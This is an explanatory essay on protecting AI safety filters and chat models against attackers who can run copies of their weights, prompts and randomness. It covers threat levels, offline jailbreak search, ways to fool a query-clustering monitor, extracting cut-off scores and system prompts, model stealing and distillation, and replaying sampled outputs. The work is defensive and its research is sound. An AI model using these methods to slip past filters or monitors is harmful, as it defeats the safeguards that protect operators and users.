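# Defending an AI system when attackers can rerun its model and randomness

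## What an attacker gains by running a copy of the defence

Some AI systems make security decisions, as when a chat model refuses a dangerous request, a content filter blocks a message, or a malware detector flags a file. Such a system is a *defender*, and an attacker looks for an input that gets past it and still does harm. The search is much easier with a *copy*, meaning any version of the defender, exact or approximate, that the attacker can run in private. The attacker tries inputs on the copy until one works, then submits only that one to the real system. Operators can respond by giving the real system something the copy lacks, such as a secret key or random choices that change with every request. Machine learning researchers have used ideas from cryptography to study how much protection this provides.

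Anyone can download Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), a model that developers place in front of a chat model to filter incoming text. It classifies text as benign, "jailbreak" (written to override the chat model's safety training) or "injection" (instructions planted in outside material, such as a web page, that the chat model might follow). It is small enough to run without a graphics processor. Meta warned in the model card that, because the release is open, attackers may use known methods to build inputs that mislead the filter.

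Suppose a company installs this filter unchanged. An attacker downloads the same file, writes a malicious message and runs the filter on it at home. If the filter labels the message "jailbreak", the attacker changes the wording and tries again, perhaps a thousand or a hundred thousand times, until a version is labelled "benign". The attacker then sends only that version to the company. The company's server runs the same file on the same text, so it produces the same label and logs a single harmless-looking request.

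Meta still considers the filter worthwhile for two reasons. A message that gets past the filter must also work on the chat model behind it, and less motivated attackers mostly reuse common tricks, which the filter catches easily. Neither fact helps much against a patient attacker who has downloaded the filter.

### The parts of a defender

A language model, including one used as a filter, processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input into output. Prompt-Guard-86M has about 278 million weights, because the 86 million in its name excludes those that represent individual tokens. Many defenders also have a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text.

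A chat model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it can always pick the most likely token, or it can use *random sampling*, which picks each token with its computed probability. The random choices normally come from a *pseudorandom generator*, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. Its starting number, the *seed*, determines the whole sequence. An attacker with the weights, the prompt and the seed may therefore be able to *replay* the defender, which means running a copy that gives exactly the output the real one will give. A plain classifier like Prompt Guard uses no random sampling, so an attacker needs only its weights and cut-off score to replay it.

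Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025), a *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, a *black-box* attacker has little or none and can at most send queries and read the answers, and *gray-box* covers everything in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) splits the black-box case by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores or only its final answer.

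### Attempts, records and gradients

The most obvious gain is that the attacker can make more attempts. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the successor to the filter above, comes in two sizes. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a repost of the card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the larger takes 92 milliseconds to check a text of 512 tokens on one data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller takes 19. Checking one text at a time, that processor could test roughly 935,000 attempts a day with the larger filter and 4.5 million with the smaller.

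Attackers without a copy can make that many attempts too, but the defender can see those attempts. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, built an automated search that learns only whether the filter flagged each query. It beat Anthropic's filters for its Claude models after about 660,000 queries and $330, and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 after about 800,000 queries and $210. These sums are trivial, but a great many of the queries set off the filters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, used accounts exempt from enforcement and expected that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. An attacker with a copy could run a search of that length unobserved, and at the speed of the larger Prompt Guard it would fit into a day on one processor.

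An attacker who searches privately denies the operator a useful record of the queries. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, notes that filters on live traffic yield evidence of how people evade them. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor that groups similar queries and has a second language model judge each group as a whole. The monitor cut the success rate of the search by Davies and colleagues from 77% of test behaviours to 0%. It cut the success rate of another search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, from 80% to 9%. But the monitor can only group queries that reach it, so it can't detect a search run on the attacker's own copy.

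The same team then tested offline preparation against such a monitor. They set up a private stand-in for the model that judges the groups, found text that made the stand-in judge an attack harmless, and added that text to every live query. Both searches then succeeded on every behaviour. However, the stand-in closely resembled the real model, and its system prompt was different but written for the same purpose.

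An attacker with a less exact copy succeeds less often. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a chat model with one filter on its input and another on its output. When they could query that system and see which part had blocked them, they succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests. When they instead prepared the attack on a proxy system and relied on *transfer*, the success against one model of an attack built on another, they succeeded on 33%. However, this preparation involved no contact with the target, so a monitor there would have had nothing to detect until the finished attacks arrived.

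An attacker who has the weights can also inspect the model's internal computation. The most useful internal signal is the *gradient*, a list of numbers giving how fast the defender's score would rise or fall if each part of the input changed slightly. It indicates which changes should bring the input closer to passing, which a bare "blocked" does not. With images, an attacker can follow the gradient almost directly, because pixel values vary smoothly. Text changes by whole tokens, so attacks on language models use the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, then test those on the model and keep the best. This is slow. Nasr and colleagues note that one standard method takes 256,000 model queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune an addition of 20 tokens.

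Researchers have disagreed about how much gradients help in attacks on language models. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks on these models "still unreliable" and recommended searching over the text itself. Five months later *Claudini* (2026) described AI agents that rewrote the attack algorithms in a loop, testing each new version and building on the results. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method got past gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI, 47.5% of the time, and the best agent-designed method did so 80% of the time. The filter always chose its most likely token in these tests, so randomness could not change the result of a prepared attack.

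An attacker can also do well with the score alone. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, retrained an open-weight filter called Shieldstral against a family of attacks and cut their success rate from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. An *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, still got past the retrained filter on 47 of 50 items. This attack had access to the retrained filter and used its score to guide a search. On 26 of the 47 items, it succeeded with ordinary benign text that had none of the structure the retraining had targeted. Testing against only the original family of attacks would have made the filter look nearly fixed.

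Attackers can also use a copy to make a filter block innocent people. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), they do this by imperceptibly altering harmless images that those people then use. The attack assumes full access to the filter's architecture and weights, which the paper calls realistic for open-weight filters.

### Five levels of knowledge

"White-box" is ambiguous when a defender contains secrets or randomness, because full knowledge may or may not include them. The defender's decision can be written as a function, f(x, w, p, k, r), where x is the input, w the weights, p the prompt, k a *key* (a secret value that stays the same over many requests and changes how the defender behaves) and r the random bits drawn for a single request. Attackers differ in which of w, p, k and r they have.

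| Level | What the attacker has | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outputs only | The live defender's answers | Weights, prompt, key, random bits |
| 2. Weights or a surrogate | Also a model to run in private | Prompt, key, random bits |
| 3. Weights and prompt | The real weights and the exact instructions | Key, random bits |
| 4. Weights, prompt and key | Everything that stays the same between requests | Each request's random bits |
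| 5. Everything | Also the random bits of each request | Nothing |

Davies and colleagues worked at level 1. The transferred attack of McKenzie and colleagues belongs at level 2, where the private model may be a *surrogate*, an approximate copy of the defender that the attacker has trained or chosen.

At level 4 the attacker can run the copy repeatedly with random bits of their own to measure how often a given input gets through, but cannot predict whether the next live request will. At level 5 the attacker knows w, p, k and r, so the defender is a deterministic function of x, and any random numbers it draws no longer protect it. An input that passes on the copy will also pass in deployment, provided the copy reproduces the computation exactly.

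Some defences have no intermediate levels. For example, Prompt Guard as Meta ships it has no system prompt, key or random draws, so anyone who downloads it and knows the cut-off score is immediately at level 5. A key can help only against attackers below level 4, and randomness only against attackers below level 5.

### Which secrets a defence may rely on

Cryptographers long ago gave up on hiding as much as possible and hoping that attackers stay at level 1. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces the reason to an 1883 article by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, who set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The third required, among other things, that the keys be easy to change. *Kerckhoffs's principle*, which Claude Shannon, the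 founder of information theory, summarised as "the enemy knows the system," now holds that security should rest on the key alone and that designers should treat everything else as public.

The principle reached machine learning partly through Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against inputs designed to cause errors. They argue that it is unreasonable to assume a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when attackers have only black-box access. A defence may keep a small amount of information back, but its designers should justify doing so, and the secret should generally meet at least two conditions:

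- It must be easily replaceable, with an efficient way to generate a new one if the old one leaks.
- It must be nonextractable, so that an attacker who can query the system learns nothing about it.

Their example of an acceptable secret is *fresh randomness*, meaning random bits that the defender draws anew for each input and that the attacker doesn't know beforehand. It meets the first condition with almost no extra effort, because the defender replaces the bits every time anyway. It can meet the second because queries reveal at most something about bits already used, as long as those bits give no clue to the next ones. A generator with a guessable seed would fail the second condition and put the attacker back at level 5. The probabilities behind the draws can be public without breaking Kerckhoffs's principle.

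A counter-example is a defender who adds the same random vector to every output. An attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the output they expected from the output they got.

A secret that meets both conditions is legitimate, but it may not be effective. If some input passes on 99 of every 100 random draws, an attacker at level 4 can discover that with a few hundred private runs, and hiding the next draw then makes the attack fail only once in a hundred tries. Kanwat found a similar weakness in hidden prompts. Shieldstral's developer writes a safety question into each prompt. In an exploratory test, an attack got every flagged request past the filter without the question's wording, using five guesses that were all wrong.

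Keyed defences for image classifiers adopted the cryptographic model early. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed one in which the attacker knows the architecture and training data and sees the outputs, but lacks the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) explicitly adopted the two conditions. Its key determines how the system transforms an image before passing it to the model. Replacing that key means retraining the model, so the defence only loosely meets the condition that the key be easily replaced. Retraining may be bearable for a small image classifier, but it would be much harder for a large language model.

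Weights are even harder to replace, because a new set must be trained, tested and installed on every machine that runs the model. They are also vulnerable to extraction. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes how an attacker who sees only a model's predictions can derive a substitute and use it to prepare other attacks. The substitute can be useful even if its weights differ from the original's. Openly released weights are no longer secret, and if Meta took down its own download page, reposts such as hipocap's would still be available.

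Keeping weights private is still useful. Because the weights were private, Davies and colleagues had to send 660,000 queries where Anthropic could see them. But an operator cannot replace leaked weights by the next morning, as it could a leaked key.

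## Listing what the attacker can copy

An operator can find out which of the five levels an attacker could reach by listing every part of the defender and asking how an outsider might get hold of it. The parts to list are the weights, the prompts, any separate filters and the *decoding settings*, which control how the software chooses each token. There are five questions to ask about each part:

1. Is it public, so that anyone can download or read it?
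2. Has it leaked, meaning that someone with permission to hold it passed it on?
3. Could someone steal it from the operator's machines or from a supplier?
4. Is it extractable, meaning that an attacker can work out some or all of it from the live system's answers?
5. Is it imitable, meaning that an attacker can train another model to give similar answers?

Someone who downloads or steals a part has an *exact copy* of it. Extraction usually yields a *partial copy*, such as the text of a prompt or one layer of a model. Imitation yields a *functional copy*, which often gives the same answers as the original but computes them differently.

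Suppose a travel company takes a model from Qwen, the open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. The result answers customers' questions, and Meta's original Prompt Guard checks each message first. The inventory might look like this:

| Part | How an attacker could get it | What they would have |
|---|---|---|
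| Filter's weights | Public | An exact copy |
| Filter's cut-off score | Extractable with a few queries | A close estimate |
| Assistant's weights | The base model is public, the fine-tuned version is not | A surrogate |
| Assistant's prompt | Extractable in conversation | Text that may contain errors |
| Assistant's decoding settings | Documented, or estimated from repeated answers | A close estimate |
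| Random bits for each answer | Out of reach if the generator is sound | Nothing |

The filter is effectively at level 5 and the assistant at level 2. The company should record both levels, because only the assistant still offers protection against an attacker who has prepared at home. It should also note that the attacker may know the assistant's prompt. The five levels don't cover this case, because they are ordered as if an attacker always gets the weights before the prompt.

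The attacker can find the cut-off score with only a few queries. They can compute the filter's score for any text on their own computer, so they send the company a text that scores 0.5 and see whether it passes. If it does, the cut-off must be higher, and they try a text that scores 0.75. Each query halves the remaining range, so after ten queries they know the cut-off to within about a thousandth.

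### Open weights and the products built on them

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An attacker can run a copy without that description, using only the weights.

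The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index of benchmarks and found when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Barry reports a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

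These gaps measure ability, not how similar the models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro may match an older Claude model on benchmarks and still refuse quite different requests, so it is not a copy of Claude. The gaps matter for an inventory because few products need the last three months of progress, which helps explain why companies build on open models.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported on a congressional investigation that cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) as examples of American companies using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which draws on the investigators' report, Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions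 with guests and hosts every day.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which carried out the investigation with the House's committee on China, warned that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee was worried about national security, but the same practice means that a company buying an AI product may not know that the model inside it is public. The company has to ask the supplier before it can fill in the first row of an inventory.

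Fine-tuning a public model leaves the attacker with a close surrogate, because the attacker also has the starting weights. A common method, *LoRA*, keeps those weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the correction might be the product of a 4,096 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 4,096 matrix. Together these contain 262,144 numbers, under 2% of the 16.8 million in the original.

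Further training can still change many of a model's refusals. Kanwat's retraining of Shieldstral would have stopped nearly all attacks in one family that had been prepared on the original public weights. But that retraining targeted those attacks, so a company that fine-tunes a model for a friendly tone and questions about its refund policy shouldn't expect the same protection.

Many separate filters are also public. Those that McKenzie and colleagues evaluated included WildGuard, ShieldGemma and two versions of Llama Guard, all of which have open weights. The team also turned two ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, into filters. They used a template to ask the model whether a message was harmful, then compared its scores for the tokens "yes" and "no". If those scores are a and b, the filter's output is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), a number between 0 and 1. An operator who builds a filter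 this way can keep only the template and the cut-off secret, because the weights are public.

These templates also included a random eight-character identifier, so even someone with the template could not predict the exact text the model would receive. This gives no protection if the filter's answer doesn't depend on the identifier, and an attacker with the weights can check that by trying a few hundred identifiers on their own hardware.

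Weights can also leak when their owner meant to restrict access. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with LLaMA and links to a copy outside Meta's account. An operator with private weights should therefore list everyone who holds them, including cloud providers and outside testers.

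### Prompts and decoding settings

A chat model receives its system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, so a user can often get it to repeat the prompt. In February 2023, Stanford student Kevin Liu did this with Microsoft's Bing Chat, and Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. A model may instead make up a plausible prompt, so an attacker can ask in several new conversations. Wording that comes back identical each time is more likely to be real.

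The prompt of a separate filter is harder to extract, because the attacker sees only "blocked" or "allowed". But they may not need the exact wording, as Kanwat's wrong guesses at Shieldstral's question showed. McKenzie and colleagues prepared attacks on filters whose prompts had no worked examples, and some still got through when transferred to their main defence, whose filter prompts did have them. Both results give operators reason to be cautious about using a secret prompt as a key.

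The *temperature*, T, is the decoding setting that affects randomness most. The software divides every token's score by T before turning the scores into probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely token more strongly, and at zero the software always picks it. Many interfaces let users choose the temperature.

If the operator hides the temperature, an attacker with the weights can estimate it from repeated answers. Suppose the copy scores token A two points higher than token B at some position. At temperature T, A is then exp(2/T) times as likely as B. If the live system picks A 88 times for every 12 times it picks B, the ratio is about 7.3 and T is about 1. If it picks A 98 times for every 2, T is about 0.5. Hiding the temperature therefore gives little protection, but knowing it gives the attacker only the distribution of the random choices. To predict the choices themselves,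 the attacker would have to recover the seed or the generator's internal state, so those belong on the list too.

### Working out weights from a model's answers

Attackers can sometimes copy part of a closed model's weights without breaking in, although operators usually assume they can't. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two of its models through the ordinary paid interface (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

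The attack relies on the structure of a language model's last layer. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers called the *hidden vector*, g. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token the model can produce. Multiplying W by g gives z, a list with one score per token. z is much longer than g. In LLaMA 7B, for example, z has 32,000 scores and g has 4,096 numbers.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why this matters. Suppose its last layer turns the hidden vector (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). Three prompts might then produce these scores:

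- (1, 2, 3, 0)
- (3, 1, 4, 5)
- (5, 5, 10, 5)

The last list is twice the first plus the second. The scores for any further prompt will also be a weighted sum of the first two lists, because they too depend on just two hidden numbers. An attacker who sees only the scores can therefore conclude that h is 2.

With a real model, the attacker collects the scores from n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. This matrix equals W times H, where H contains the n hidden vectors. Its *rank*, the largest number of columns you can pick so that none is a combination of the others, cannot exceed h, and with enough varied prompts it equals h. Rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others, so the team used singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a matrix into independent directions and gives the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after about the h-th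 direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, the method estimated h as 2,047.

The same decomposition gives the attacker the last layer W up to a linear transformation, as WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The scores alone don't determine G, because a model with last layer WG and hidden vector G⁻¹g would produce the same scores: (WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg.

No commercial interface that the team knew of returned every score. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a *logit bias*, a bonus or penalty, to the scores of tokens they chose. The team could build up the full list of scores by using the bias to bring other tokens into the top five. OpenAI confirmed that every size the team found was correct.

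| OpenAI model | Size of hidden vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (not carried out) |

This result gives an attacker very little to work with. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer has about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. The earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, and a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains that even one such step breaks the argument. An attacker can't run the last layer on its own, so having it still leaves them at level 1. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper and finds that if a layer there has a narrow bottleneck,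 an attacker can work out its width from the scores. This tells the attacker more about the model's shape but still doesn't give them a model they can run.

The rank argument also doesn't work against a typical filter, because it requires more output scores than the filter has hidden dimensions. Prompt Guard, for example, has only three outputs.

The team notified the companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, so the attack is still possible but needs more queries. The team's best method without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, about fifteen times the 0.25 needed with them. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and its models were not vulnerable. An inventory should therefore include every optional setting and output of the interface,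 since whether this attack worked at all depended on one setting, logit bias.

### Training an imitation

An attacker who can't get the weights can train another model on the defender's answers, which is called *distillation*. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In 2026, several disclosures showed how much outsiders were distilling these companies' models.

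In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven laboratories by September, and that one of Alibaba's involved 151 million exchanges.

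NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made similar accusations that month. It named six companies and described how requests reached American models through resellers and proxies that hid who was asking. The figures come from one side, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI industry as a whole.

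The numbers weaken one argument for keeping weights private, that attackers must then send their queries where the operator can see them. The campaign Anthropic described in June averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might send. To detect it, an operator has to connect thousands of accounts that each look fairly normal. Attackers who probe a filter are easier to notice because so many of their queries trigger it.

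A distilled model may also be a poor copy of a defender. The campaigns targeted skills such as reasoning, coding and tool use, and Anthropic considers models made this way unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) provides similar evidence from a surrogate trained only on answers from the medical model Meditron. The surrogate was significantly more permissive on 5,000 harmful prompts than either comparison model. An automated search then beat the surrogate in all 100 test cases, but that success would be of little use to an attacker if Meditron itself refused the same prompts.

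In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In each round, the small model answered a batch of prompts, the commercial system scored the answers, and training rewarded those with high scores. The team then generated new variations of the prompts on which the two systems differed most, and used them in the next round. The queries cost less than $85.

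The reported "rule matching rate" of above 0.92 between ChatGPT and the surrogate built to imitate it comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values. Two systems can agree about ethics and still block different messages. A more direct test used Llama Guard to rate the toxicity of answers to jailbreak prompts. ChatGPT scored 0.025 and the surrogate scored 0.201, eight times as high. On prompt injections the scores were closer, at 0.164 and 0.219. The surrogate had learned something, since it did better than surrogates made with older methods on nearly all of these toxicity tests, but it was much laxer than ChatGPT on jailbreaks.

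The team also reports that its attack "transfers", meaning that a surrogate trained on jailbreaks could recognise injections, and vice versa. It did not test whether inputs that fool the surrogate also get past ChatGPT, which is what an attacker would most want to know.

### How well attacks carry over from a copy

An attacker who already has the exact weights may still do better by attacking a surrogate. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that safety training creates a kind of filter in only part of a chat model's network. To find it, they kept just the first layers of an open model and trained a simple classifier on the output of those layers to predict whether the full model would refuse.

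They did this for five open models. Surrogates with as little as 20% of the layers predicted refusals with an F1 score above 80%. F1 accounts for both missed refusals and false alarms, and 100% is perfect. But agreement on ordinary prompts was a poor guide to agreement under attack. When the team attacked the full models and passed the successful inputs to the surrogates, those with less than half the layers often reacted differently.

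The team then reversed the test, attacking the surrogates and trying the resulting attacks on the full models. Attacks developed on a surrogate with half of Llama 2's layers succeeded on the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% when the same gradient method targeted the full model directly. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks' goals. A direct attack tries to make the model begin with a particular sentence agreeing to help, while an attack on the surrogate only has to turn "refuse" into "comply", and many different answers would count. The surrogate also needs about half the memory, so the attack can run on a good consumer graphics card.

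The 70% success rate is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. The team counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing dangerous. They also extracted their surrogates from the real model, so the method requires its weights. The method threatens a company that runs Llama 2 unchanged, but the result is not evidence that anyone could extract a similar classifier from ChatGPT through its interface.

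Attackers without the real weights have had mixed results. Attacks that Sabolić and colleagues prepared on a close stand-in succeeded every time, while those that McKenzie and colleagues prepared on their proxy system succeeded 33% of the time. This suggests that it matters a great deal how closely the stand-in matches the target, though the comparison is rough because the two teams attacked different kinds of defence. Both teams also attacked defences that researchers had assembled for testing, so the rate against a commercial service could be higher or lower, and neither figure is a reliable estimate for an operator's own system.

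Operators are better placed than any attacker to measure the rate. A company with a fine-tuned model can run standard attacks on the public base model, keep the inputs that succeed, and count how many also get past its own version. A company with a closed model can do the same using several popular open ones. The result belongs in the inventory beside the level, because Level 2 covers both an attacker whose surrogate is right nine times out of ten and one whose surrogate is almost worthless, which call for very different defences.

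## Checking whether exact outputs can be reproduced

An attacker who has a chat model's exact weights usually also has to reproduce its random choices to replay its answers. How hard that is depends on how the software picks each token and where it gets its random numbers.

### From scores to words

Suppose a chat model is about to answer a dangerous request and can start with only three tokens: "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well". It gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The software then picks one in four steps:

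1. Divide every score by the temperature, T. If T is 1, the scores don't change.
2. Raise e to the power of each score, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and divide each result by their total, 11.107. These are the probabilities.
3. Lay the probabilities end to end, so that each token has its own interval between 0 and 1.
4. Take a number u between 0 and 1 from the pseudorandom generator, and pick the token whose interval contains it.

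| Token | Score | Probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 |
| Sure | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 |
| Well | 0 | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 |

If u is 0.6875, the software picks "Sure". It adds that token to the text, the model computes scores for the next position, and the generator supplies a new u. A 500-token answer uses 500 values of u.

The same u can pick a different token under different settings. At T = 0.5, the interval for "Sorry" runs from 0 to 0.867, so a u of 0.6875 produces a refusal. Another common setting, *top-p*, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a chosen total. At T = 1 with a total of 0.9, the software drops "Well" and rescales the other two. The interval for "Sorry" then ends at 0.731, so the same u again produces a refusal.

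The values of u come from the generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes a popular type that computes each number from the one before. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Dividing that remainder by 16 gives u. Starting from a seed of 8, the generator first produces 11, 10 and 5, so the first three values of u are 0.6875, 0.625 and 0.3125.

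Anyone who starts this generator at 8 gets the same numbers in the same order. If their copy of the model also computes the same probabilities, it will pick "Sure" and go on to produce the same answer. A seed of 7 gives a first u of 0.375, so the model picks "Sorry". Real models' refusals can change with the seed too. The output also depends on the position in the sequence. If another request has already used the first number from seed 8, this request gets 0.625 and the model refuses.

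### What an exact replay needs

To be sure of reproducing a whole answer, an attacker needs all of the following:

- **The weights**, in the form the server uses. Many operators round the weights to save memory, and a copy with unrounded weights gives slightly different scores.
- **The full prompt**, including the system prompt, earlier messages and anything the software inserts, such as today's date. The random identifiers that McKenzie and colleagues put in their filter templates would count too.
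- **The decoding settings**, such as temperature and top-p.
- **The generator and the sampling method.** The same seed produces different numbers in different generators, and different software may use those numbers differently.
- **The seed and the position** in the sequence.
- **Numerically identical computation**, down to how the processor rounds each sum.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, shows why the sampling method is on the list. For reproducible sampling, it adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token has the same chance of being picked as it would with the interval method. But an attacker who used the right seed with the interval method would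 generally get different text.

A random number generator's seed and position are also easy to store. *Generator*, a documentation page for PyTorch, the machine learning library on which much of this software runs, describes functions for saving a generator's state and restoring it later. An operator can use them to reproduce a suspicious answer exactly. An attacker who obtains the saved state before the server uses the next random numbers can use them to generate the server's answers in advance.

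Attackers usually need to know only whether the defender will block the input, not the whole answer. A copy whose output differs at the hundredth token can still predict that correctly.

### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the random seed has no effect. The same prompt should then give the same text every time, but on most commercial services it doesn't.

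The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers such as 0.1 to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. If you add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, you get 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If you do the subtraction first, you get 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He shuffled and summed the same eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

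The calculations that a language model uses to produce text do not depend on which part of the processor finishes first. Many engineers thought the order of additions varied because graphics processors run thousands of calculations at once and add up the results as they arrive. Horace He tested this by repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical to the last bit.

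A model's exact outputs depend on how many requests the server is handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each core of the processor can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine their partial totals. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The user can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random, even though the server would give the same result for exactly the same batch.

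Most of these differences are too small to affect the choice of token. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can determine which one scores higher. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers can become increasingly different.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. However, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, where the model was naming Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

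*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the type or number of graphics processors, like changing the batch, alters a model's answers. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, were especially sensitive. An attacker who runs a copy of the model on a gaming card may therefore get different text than the original produces in a data centre, but they could rent the same kind of processor.

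### Making servers deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the operations that involve long sums so that each sum always happens in the same order, which it calls *batch invariance*. To add up 1,000 items, ordinary software might use four groups of 250 when it needs to keep four cores busy, and a different number of groups when it doesn't. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, leaving 232 items in the last group, however busy the server is. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

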